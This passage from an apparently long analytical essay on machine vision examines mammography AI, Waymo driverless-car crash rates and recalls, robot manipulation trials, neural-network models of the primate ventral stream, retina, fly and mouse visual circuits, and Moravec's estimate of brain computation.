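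As with everyday photographs, how AI compares with people depends on which human results are used. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of sixteen studies in which AI did better than radiologists reading mammograms for an experiment, but about as well as radiologists had done in actual screening. Radiologists may do worse in experiments because they lack information they would normally have, or because the mix of cases is unusual.

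The mix of cases also affects how far anyone can trust an alarm. About 9% of the examinations in the Norwegian sample came from women with cancer, compared with about 0.8% in the Swedish trial. Suppose a system detects 80.5% of cancers and correctly clears 98.5% of other women:

| Women with cancer, per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, as in the Norwegian sample | 72 | 14 | 84% |
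| 8, as in the Swedish trial | 6 | 15 | 30% |

The system is equally accurate in both rows, but in real screening most of its alarms are false. A benchmark with many cancers would not show this unless its designers corrected for the higher cancer rate.

Progress on reading mammograms may also be slowing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a program that ranks mammograms by risk. The newer one gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. Several systems have reached almost the same overall accuracy on Norwegian data, and the researchers suggest this may be close to the maximum for AI alone. If so, the limit could lie in the X-rays, because some tumours may have been too small or too well hidden for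 any person or machine to see at the time.

Mammograms suit machine vision unusually well because technicians take them from standard angles with standard equipment, and the program has to answer only one question about each image. The Swedish trial is strong evidence that machine vision can help specialists with such a task, but it provides almost no evidence of how well it would work in kitchens or at road crossings, where the important object could be anything.

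### Driverless cars and human crash rates

A car has to interpret a much wider range of scenes. The largest public record comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

Researchers compare the cars with human drivers by dividing crashes by miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, did this for the first 56.7 million driverless miles. It drew human crash rates from police reports and state estimates of miles driven, then compared eleven types of crash. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, 96% fewer at intersections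 and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers, according to TechSpot. In Austin they crashed slightly more often, but they had driven few miles there at the time. TechSpot also notes that companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes both, but a company that publishes only crashes can't be compared with human drivers in this way.

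These comparisons have several sources of error. People don't report every minor crash to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Crash rates also vary from street to street, so a fair comparison has to use human drivers in the same areas. Deaths are still too rare to compare with much confidence. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three over the distance Waymo had covered.

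The figures are good enough to conclude that the cars crash much less often than the average driver where they operate, but not that they see better. The human average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. A machine that interpreted scenes somewhat worse than an attentive person could still have far fewer crashes because it monitors every direction all the time.

### School buses and closed lanes

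Crash rates also leave out mistakes that happen to hurt no one. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Drivers must stop for these signals because children may be about to cross. The company issued a software recall in December 2025 and said it had installed the fix in all its cars by November 17.

The correction may not have worked. On November 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into the recall, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the reported incidents happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the growing fleet drove many more miles in the later period. Still, the cars kept making mistakes even though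 engineers knew exactly which situation caused them, which fits Malik's warning that the last fraction of a percent takes the longest.

Other failures in 2026 involved temporary changes to the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from state freeways after three of them drove into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Another tried to get past a police car during a traffic break, in which an officer holds back the traffic behind. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes two more recalls the company filed days later, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

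Outsiders can't easily tell how many of these were failures of perception. A car that passes a school bus may have missed the stop arm, or it may have detected the arm and applied the wrong rule. The distinction matters to engineers, but it matters less for judging visual interpretation, which includes working out what is going on. A human driver who had never heard of a traffic break would probably still stay behind the police car, because it is fairly obvious what the officer wants.

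Millions of miles of driving revealed these weaknesses, which a benchmark from 2025 would have caught only if its designers had thought to test for them. But a regulator hears only about failures that somebody noticed and reported, so the true number of incidents may be higher than the known number.

### Lidar, maps and chosen streets

Waymo's cars have three kinds of help that human drivers don't. The most important is lidar, a sensor that measures distance by sending out a short pulse of laser light and timing its reflection. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, and the object is 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this many thousands of times a second in different directions to build a 3D picture of the surroundings, even in the dark.

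Lidar measures distance directly, while a person has to infer it from flat images on the retina. It would prevent mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's about the falling "T" and the stop sign, because a car with lidar would have measured the distance to both. Lidar helps much less with identifying an object, and not at all with working out what a police officer wants. Waymo's cars also carry radar, which measures the speed of other vehicles and works well in fog.

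The second kind of help is a detailed map. Before opening a service, the company records the position of lanes, kerbs, traffic lights and crossings. A car can then work out where it is by comparing its sensor readings with the map, which also shows where to look for a traffic light before it comes into view. People use their memory of familiar streets in a similar way, but they can also drive through a town they have never visited.

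Maps help least when the road has changed. Yesterday's map still shows a lane as open after it has closed, and an officer waving cars through a red light overrides the signal marked on the map. Both of the recalls over temporary conditions involved a conflict of this kind, which is probably not a coincidence. In such places a car has to rely on interpreting the scene, as a person does.

The company also limits where and when the cars drive. It picked the cities, decided when to allow freeways, and can keep cars off the road in bad weather. These limits are sensible for safety, but they keep some of the most difficult scenes out of the record, so we can't use the Phoenix statistics to predict how a car would do on an unmapped mountain road in snow.

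The safety record is still impressive as engineering, but a fleet that used only cameras, without detailed maps, would be a closer test of human-level visual interpretation. Tesla relies on cameras, so a long record of driverless miles in its cars would be especially useful. Outsiders would need data on both mileage and crashes to make the comparison.

Lidar also weakens one argument for a long wait. If the practical goal is a machine that understands its surroundings, engineers can measure depth instead of solving every problem of inferring it from images. Human-level scene understanding with extra sensors could arrive years before human-level vision from cameras alone, and many users wouldn't care about the difference.

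### Robots on a car production line

Robots have a much shorter track record in the workplace. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots and reported a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One AI model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

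Picking one bracket from a heap tests perception because the parts overlap and lie at odd angles, but the robot's makers could prepare for this task. The chief executive of Apptronik, which builds the robot, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and dropped only slightly on the real line. The small drop is encouraging because vision systems often do worse outside the laboratory. But Song (宋, 2026) points out in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot had to work.

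The reliability of a 96% success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate is almost certainly at least 94%. What counts as an attempt also matters. If 96% is the rate for each part, the robot would get all the parts in a set of ten right only 66% of the time (0.96^10), and somebody would have to check every set.

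The same model did less well on a wider range of tasks in the laboratory. The Chinese technology site 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the robot closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took a hanging mug down and set it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. Progress was fast, since the previous model had never managed the toolbox or the dustpan, but a robot that failed at the mug task one time in four would still be too unreliable for household use.

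### Language models in charge of a robot

General-purpose language models can control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

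GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2, but its results varied sharply by task. It succeeded in all 40 of its attempts at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a moving cart, and walking to a goal without disturbing any packages, which every model did successfully. It succeeded in only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

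This was a simulation, so unlike in deployment, a broken dish had no consequences and the rooms contained only what the designers had put in them. Tests on physical robots have produced lower scores. The robotics company XDOF gave GPT-6.2 Astra control of a two-armed robot for 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and the model succeeded 41.2% of the time. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had managed 19.6%, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

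Progress has been quick on other robot tests too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. In August 2026, the best system could complete 25% of the tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 17% a year earlier. By November, the share had reached 43%. Playground estimates that, at the recent pace, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one leading benchmark within a year. Three months of data is a very short basis for such a projection, as the ImageNet scores of 2010 and 2011 showed, and most tasks on physical robots remain unsolved.

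Robots often fail for reasons other than poor vision. Anthropic found that results depended heavily on how researchers connected a model to a robot. Models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already handle the movement, even though they were interpreting the same kinds of scene. A model that can't load a dishwasher may identify the plate and the rack correctly but be unable to put the plate in the rack.

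Robots can also succeed at some difficult tasks with little sensing. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of such tasks says he "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with vision and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots learned to do both from video demonstrations, without force sensors. However, a robot can learn to insert a key from hundreds of demonstrations without understanding the rest of the room.

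The aid Malik proposed for blind people would separate perception from movement much better than a robot does, because the user does the walking and reaching. A trial could record how often such a device gave a wrong warning or missed one in users' own homes and streets, and compare it with a sighted companion. That would measure everyday visual interpretation more directly than crash rates or counts of packed brackets.

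## Models of the brain's visual system

Comparing machine vision with the brain is useful for forecasting, even if reliable machine vision doesn't need to resemble the brain. If machine vision became more brain-like as it improved, neuroscience might show what current systems lack. Neuroscientists also model particular pieces of visual tissue, such as a retina or part of a fly's brain, and the results show how much of biological vision researchers can reproduce so far.

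### Predicting neurons with a network

Most comparisons between vision networks and the brain involve the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in people and monkeys. Signals from the eyes enter it at V1, where many neurons respond to edges at particular angles. They then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to complex things such as faces. The layers of a vision network respond to a similar sequence of features, from edges to whole objects.

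To measure the resemblance, researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network:

1. They record how strongly each of the animal's neurons responds to each picture.
2. They run the pictures through the network and save the outputs of all the units in one layer.
3. For each neuron, they find the weighted sum of those outputs that best matches the neuron's responses to most of the pictures.
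4. They use the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures, and calculate the correlation between predicted and real responses.
5. They divide this by the highest correlation any model could achieve, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time the animal sees the same picture.

If a network's predictions for a neuron have a correlation of 0.56 with the neuron's responses, and the neuron's variability limits any model to 0.8, the network's score is 0.56/0.8, or 0.7. Squaring the score gives 0.49, so the network accounts for about half of the neuron's predictable variation. Some papers report the correlation and others report the share of variation, so 0.5 in one paper can mean the same as 0.25 in another.

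A high score means that a weighted sum of the layer's unit activations can predict the neuron's responses well. It doesn't mean that any single unit behaves like the neuron, or that the network and the brain compute their responses in the same way.

### From rising scores to a plateau

Early results were encouraging. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) describes recordings from 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex while the animals saw 5,760 pictures of objects such as boats, chairs and faces against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers tested thousands of small networks on the same pictures and found that networks that recognized objects better also predicted the recordings better. Among networks selected for recognition, the correlation between recognition and prediction was 0.78.

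The team also built a larger network for recognizing objects, without using any brain recordings. It accounted for 48.5% of the predictable variation at the typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. An imaginary observer that knew the correct category of every object would have predicted the neurons' responses less well, so the network's success didn't come just from getting the categories right. The result suggested that engineers would produce better models of the brain as a by-product of improving object recognition.

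By 2023, higher accuracy on ImageNet no longer seemed to make networks better at predicting how neurons respond. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures but looked at many points in each one, so the researchers could map which parts of a picture made a neuron respond. The networks that did better on ImageNet tended to predict these maps less well. One network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as another with 84.9%.

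The maps also showed that the neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, while the best-matching units in the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds. This difference may explain the mismatch. Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks to rely on the parts of each picture that people had marked as important in an online game. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others, so the mismatch came more from the training than from the networks' design.

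In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that networks predicted IT better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then worse as it rose further. EVA-02, the network that learned to repeat many of ImageNet's wrong labels, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

These comparisons used networks that different teams had trained in different ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scale. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, instead trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of photographs. They compared the networks with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. They also compared them with behaviour, meaning which objects a viewer confuses with which. They fitted a curve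 to each kind of score:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

As the computing used in training increases, the neural score, which has a maximum of 1, approaches 0.48 but never passes it. The gap to 0.48 is proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.16, so halving the gap takes 2^(1/0.16), or about 76, times as much computing.

The behavioural score approaches a perfect match extremely slowly. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would take roughly 450 billion times as much computing (5^(1/0.06)). The curve is therefore good evidence that larger networks confuse objects in a more human-like way, but weak evidence that growing larger will ever make them match people closely.

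Linsley and colleagues found that the match between networks and the brain declined, while Gokce and Schrimpf found that it levelled off. A larger study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), supports the plateau. It used eight sets of recordings, including electrode recordings from monkeys and several kinds of human brain scan, and the match levelled off on all eight. Large networks from other teams, which were not used to fit the curves, followed the same pattern. Among networks trained on labelled photographs, the more accurate ones still matched the brain better on average, but the gains shrank as accuracy rose.

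The eight sets don't include the detailed maps from the 2023 study, so newer networks could still be getting worse at predicting which part of a picture a neuron responds to. Either way, improving a network's recognition no longer makes it much more similar to the brain.

Training on brain recordings has helped only a little. When Gokce and colleagues trained one network on both photographs and recordings, its average match rose from 0.529 to 0.535, and its accuracy at recognizing objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The improvement was real, since training on one kind of recording usually improved predictions of other kinds, and it grew with the amount of data. But the gain was so small that it would take far more recordings to make much difference.

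The score depends much more on the recordings used to find the weights in step 3. Gokce and colleagues found that the match rose steadily as they used more pictures for this step, without any change to the network. For four of the eight sets, the fitted curve rises to a perfect score. The absolute scores also depend on the kind of recording. With all the available data and ordinary weighted sums, the average was 0.80 for a large set of electrode recordings from monkeys, but 0.25 for one set of scalp electrode recordings from people. The 0.48 plateau therefore does not mean that machine vision has come 48% of the way to the brain.

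All of these pictures were still, and the researchers averaged or simplified the timing of the responses. Recognizing a prank or predicting a skateboarder's path depends on motion, which the dorsal stream, a second chain of visual areas, helps to process. According to *STSBench*, few researchers have studied that stream with natural footage.

Recognition scores kept rising after the match with neurons levelled off, so the plateau doesn't show that machine vision has stopped improving. Machines evidently don't need to become more brain-like to name objects in photographs. Their reliance on backgrounds is a more practical concern when something is out of place, like the boat in the driveway.

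### What a high score proves

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers and colleagues made the more basic objection that two systems can respond similarly to a set of pictures for different reasons. If every elephant in the set has an elephant's shape and skin, a network that uses only the skin can predict the activity of a neuron that responds only to the shape. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to separate shape from skin, as in the pictures of cats with elephant skin.

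Psychologists have run experiments of this kind for over a century. According to *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Bowers and colleagues thought nobody had adequately tested networks against the findings, and they did not think a high score on ordinary pictures could make up for this.

Critics of the article published replies alongside it. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others argued that a theory of vision has to take actual pictures as input and predict responses to them. They said that if networks fail a psychology experiment, researchers should add it to the shared benchmarks and look for a model that passes. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of one network doesn't refute the whole approach.

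Other researchers have run the experiments. *Human-like dissociations* reports that networks reproduce a known human pattern in which some changes to a picture affect confidence and accuracy differently. One success doesn't settle the matter, and it is unclear how many would. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) had pointed out in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* that researchers often don't know which human functions a model needs to reproduce. For example, unless they agree on whether a network should be fooled by illusions, they can't say whether resisting one counts as a failure.

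Bowers and colleagues seem to have been right about the scores. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, an earlier study of human brain scans, found that networks of very different designs predicted visual areas equally well after training and fitting, so the scores can't show which network works most like a brain. A network may not even need its early layers to match early brain areas to predict brain activity. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain activity, and the networks learned to predict it without forming the usual sequence from simple to complex representations.

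The replies were right that the remedy is a harder test. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, using scans of ten people who each watched more than a thousand three-second videos. They first tested 47 models with the standard method. V-JEPA 2, the video-prediction model, scored highest overall. In most visual areas, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did, leaving almost no room for improvement by this measure.

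They then examined how each brain area relates to all the others. Suppose that activity in one person's V4 closely resembles activity in another person's V4, somewhat resembles activity in V2, and barely resembles activity in an area that processes motion. A network layer that stands in for V4 should resemble the three areas to the same degrees. These patterns were very stable from person to person, but even the highest-scoring models often failed to reproduce them. Models that had seemed equivalent on the standard test also differed sharply on this one.

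Höfling and colleagues suggest holding models to different standards for different uses. A model that only predicts brain activity can be useful, for example in choosing which pictures to show in an experiment. A claim that a model computes what the brain computes needs stronger evidence. That evidence doesn't yet exist for any of the models of human vision as a whole, so researchers looking for a closer copy have turned to modeling smaller pieces of tissue.

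### The retina

The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the easiest parts of the visual system to model. Its light-detecting cells pass signals through a few more layers of cells to the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Researchers can keep a retina alive in a dish, project a film onto it and record all the signals that a group of ganglion cells would have sent to the brain.

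Linsley and colleagues (2025) describe work in which researchers trained networks from scratch to predict recordings from the salamander retina. Unlike models of inferotemporal (IT) cortex, these networks did not need to learn object recognition first. The researchers then examined the networks' internal units to find out how they produced effects that were poorly understood in the real retina. These effects include motion anticipation, in which the ganglion cells' response to a moving object runs ahead to make up for the delay in processing, and a burst of activity when a moving object suddenly reverses.

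Experimenters can therefore use the networks both to predict recordings and to identify possible mechanisms to look for in the tissue. But a retina does very little visual interpretation. It detects contrast and movement, and other parts of the brain recognize a moving shape as a dog.

### Motion detection in the fly

Models of the retina and IT start from recordings of activity. Another approach starts from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. AI now does much of the tracing.

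A connectome records which neurons connect and how many synapses (points of contact) they share, but not how strong a synapse is or how fast a neuron reacts. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could infer these missing values from the circuit's task.

Researchers modelled the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. A fly's eye consists of 700 to 900 small units in a hexagonal grid, and nearly the same circuit repeats behind each one. The researchers combined earlier maps of this circuit, which contains 64 types of cell, and repeated the circuit at 721 points. Their network had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

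The repetition greatly reduced the number of unknown values. The team assumed that all cells of one type react at the same speed and have the same resting voltage, and that ten synapses between two types are twice as strong as five. This left 734 unknowns, compared with well over a million without the connectome. They set these values by training the network to estimate the direction and speed of motion in video, without using any recordings of a fly's neural activity.

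They could therefore test the network against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly respond when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Experimenters had classified 32 cell types this way, and the typical prediction of the ten best versions of the network was correct for all 32. The network also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to bright edges moving in particular directions and T5 cells to dark ones, while the cells that feed into them are not selective for direction.

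Further experiments showed that both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknowns, the network still predicted responses to brightness well, but not responses to direction. Trained networks also did poorly when the researchers specified only which cell types connect to which, without the detailed wiring.

This model of motion detection in flies is probably the best example of an emulation of a visual circuit, since it predicted the activity of specific cell types without being fitted to that activity. The method relies on knowing what the circuit is for, so that the model can be trained on the same task. Neuroscientists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, but nobody could specify a comparable training task for most parts of a human brain. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and chemicals that change how neurons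 respond, and covers only the early stages of seeing motion.

Wiring can also suggest a function that nobody has confirmed. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from connections alone that six types of fly neuron belong to a circuit for seeing shapes. He predicted that these neurons respond to the angle of lines in a small part of the scene. Experimenters can test this by recording from the neurons.

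### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

Researchers in the MICrONS project recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. They then sliced up about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue and mapped its connectome, which included roughly 500 million synapses (*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025). They therefore know what many of the neurons responded to and which other neurons those neurons connected with.

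The best-known model from this work learned from neurons' activity instead of their wiring. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. Their network takes in a video and the mouse's gaze direction, running speed and pupil size, because visual neurons respond differently when the mouse is active or alert. A shared core turns these inputs into features, and a separate set of weights for each neuron predicts that neuron's activity from the features.

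The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. To model another mouse, they kept the core fixed and trained only the other parts. They needed less than 30 minutes of recordings to reach a correlation of 0.65 with the new mouse's neural activity, compared with more than an hour when they trained a whole network from scratch. The core had evidently learned something that mouse brains have in common.

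The model was trained only on videos of natural scenes, but it also predicted responses to flashing dots, moving dots, drifting stripes and patterned noise. For drifting stripes, 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse were enough for a correlation of 0.55. This matters because a model that had only memorized typical responses to natural scenes would have failed on artificial patterns.

Neuroscientists can use such a model to continue experimenting after they have sliced the brain. They can show the model thousands of pictures, find the ones that a neuron should respond to most strongly, and compare what the neuron responds to with its connections.

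The model is still far from a copy of the tissue. A correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% (0.65²) of a neuron's predictable variation. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined how activity in the model changes over time and concluded that the model, which it calls a "partial digital twin", processes visual input differently from a mouse.

More brain recordings would probably improve such models. *OmniMouse* (2026) used data from over 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice, and its predictions kept improving with more data, but enlarging the network beyond a moderate size did not help. Recordings are harder to collect than the training data for multimodal models, which could draw on a vast supply of existing pictures and text. Every minute of recording requires an animal, a microscope and an experimenter.

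Scores for such models can also look better than they should because researchers often leave out neurons that are hard to predict. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* analysed only the 14,504 of 29,608 recorded mouse neurons that responded consistently to repeated pictures, which is reasonable because no model can predict random activity. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) instead kept only the monkey neurons for which the model's predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the real responses. In V1, 84% of the neurons met this condition, compared with only 52% in V4, which is closer to object recognition.

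### Whole fly nervous systems in simulated bodies

In 2024 a consortium of laboratories published a connectome of all 139,255 neurons in a female fruit fly's brain. A connectome of a male's entire central nervous system followed in September 2026. Researchers can now simulate all these neurons and connect them to a simulated body.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did this with 172,433 cells from a map of another female fly's brain and nerve cord. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour and did not train the network. Smells and approaching objects activated the appropriate sensory neurons, and motor neuron activity moved the legs. The simulated fly then had to find sources of odour behind walls.

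| Version of the simulation | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Shuffled wiring, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The first version's leg movements, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The shuffled version is the most informative comparison because it shows that the particular pattern of connections matters. But when Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles, only seven passed all of their criteria. The signal that makes a fly jump away from danger did not reach the jumping muscle's neuron until they added an electrical synapse by hand, because the connectome doesn't include electrical synapses. An odour activated 68% of the cells that should represent it sparsely, compared with 5 to 10% in a real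 fly.

This simulated fly could hardly see. Whenever an object approached, the program directly activated neurons that carry visual signals from the optic lobes to the central brain, bypassing the eyes and nearly all of the circuitry that Lappalainen and colleagues had modelled. The experiment is good evidence that wiring can produce useful behaviour without training, but it is not an emulation of a fly's vision.

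Realistic behaviour can also be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) deliberately linked a worm's connectome to a fly's simulated body. They trained an extra network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated body walked like a fly. A worm has no legs, so the walking came from the training and is not evidence of how either animal works. Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by using fixed rules for the legs and comparing the real wiring with shuffled wiring.

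The same caution applies to the fly simulations that spread on social media after the release of the male connectome. In one, a virtual fly appeared to play the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code behind several of these simulations and found that most did not connect sensing to movement in a complete loop. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

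The group behind the 2024 model of fly vision is now extending its method to movement. At a neuroscience conference in November 2026, Mason McGill presented a model that links each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许悦, 2026) reports that when the researchers prompted the model to turn left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the model walked forward also made it turn. If the team joins this model to its earlier one, a simulated fly could steer by what its modelled eyes detect.

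### What the models leave out

Each of these models reproduces some functions of the tissue and omits others:

| Model | Learning from experience | Signals from the rest of the brain | Body and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamander retina | none | none | none |
| Fly motion detection | none | none | none |
| Mouse visual cortex | none | only indirect signs, such as pupil size | takes in gaze and running, but produces no behaviour |
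| Fly brain and nerve cord | one simple kind, for smells | included, but with little real vision | simplified walking |

Learning may be the most important thing these models leave out. Researchers train some of them, but only to find the models' unknown values, not to simulate how an animal learns during its life. After training, the model of a mouse's visual cortex responds to a new object the same way however often it appears, while a real mouse becomes familiar with it.

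Some evidence suggests that ordinary network training can imitate this kind of change. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* compared monkeys that had learned to tell new objects apart with monkeys that had not. IT neurons distinguished the objects more clearly in the trained animals. When the researchers trained networks on the task with the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, the networks' internal activity changed in much the same way. This suggests that future models could include learning, though it doesn't show that the brain uses the same method.

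Missing signals from the rest of the brain are a bigger problem for models of cortex than for models of the retina. In a mammal, activity in the visual cortex depends on what the animal expects, wants and pays attention to. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains the ends of many fibres that carry this information, but not the cells that send it. Modellers can only infer these signals from signs such as pupil size, which may be one reason so much of the neurons' activity remains unexplained.

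The models are also tiny compared with a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons:

| Tissue | Neurons | How many times more the human brain has |
|---|---|---|
| Model of fly motion detection | 45,669 | 1.9 million |
| Mouse neurons recorded for MICrONS | over 70,000 | up to 1.2 million |
| Whole brain of a female fly | 139,255 | 620,000 |
| Whole brain of a mouse | about 70 million | 1,200 |

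Counting neurons understates the difference, because human neurons have many more connections. The map that Minnick and colleagues used contains 35.7 million synapses. Orhan roughly estimates that human vision alone uses 100 trillion connections, 2.8 million times as many.

The main obstacle to simulating a fly's brain is finding out what the connectome omits, such as the strength of each synapse, which requires experiments on living animals. Computing power is less of an obstacle, since *FPGAFly* (2026) describes how to run a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single programmable chip.

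As with the first two ImageNet scores, there are too few complete connectomes to support a forecast by extrapolation. The first, published in 1986, covered a worm with 302 neurons, and the fly brain published in 2024 had 461 times as many. If the number of neurons kept doubling at that rate, every 4.3 years, a human connectome would be complete in about 2107. Starting instead from the fly larva brain published in 2023, which had 3,016 neurons, gives a doubling time of under four months and a date of 2030.

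A human connectome would also be only a starting point for emulating human vision, because the fly simulations still lack important details years after researchers mapped much of the fly's wiring. If human-level visual interpretation depended on such an emulation, 50 years could easily be too short. But engineers built today's multimodal models without a detailed map of any brain.

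## From one brain function to general intelligence

It may be possible to estimate how much computing a brain does without copying it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known attempt in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He worked out how fast a computer must be to do the retina's job, then scaled that speed up to the whole brain. If this method works, a small visual function that machines can already perform is enough to predict when they could match all of human thought.

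### Moravec's calculation

About a million nerve fibres run from each retina to the brain. In Moravec's account, each one reports on edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. He knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

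Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Deep Blue and Kasparov were closely matched, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that share, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

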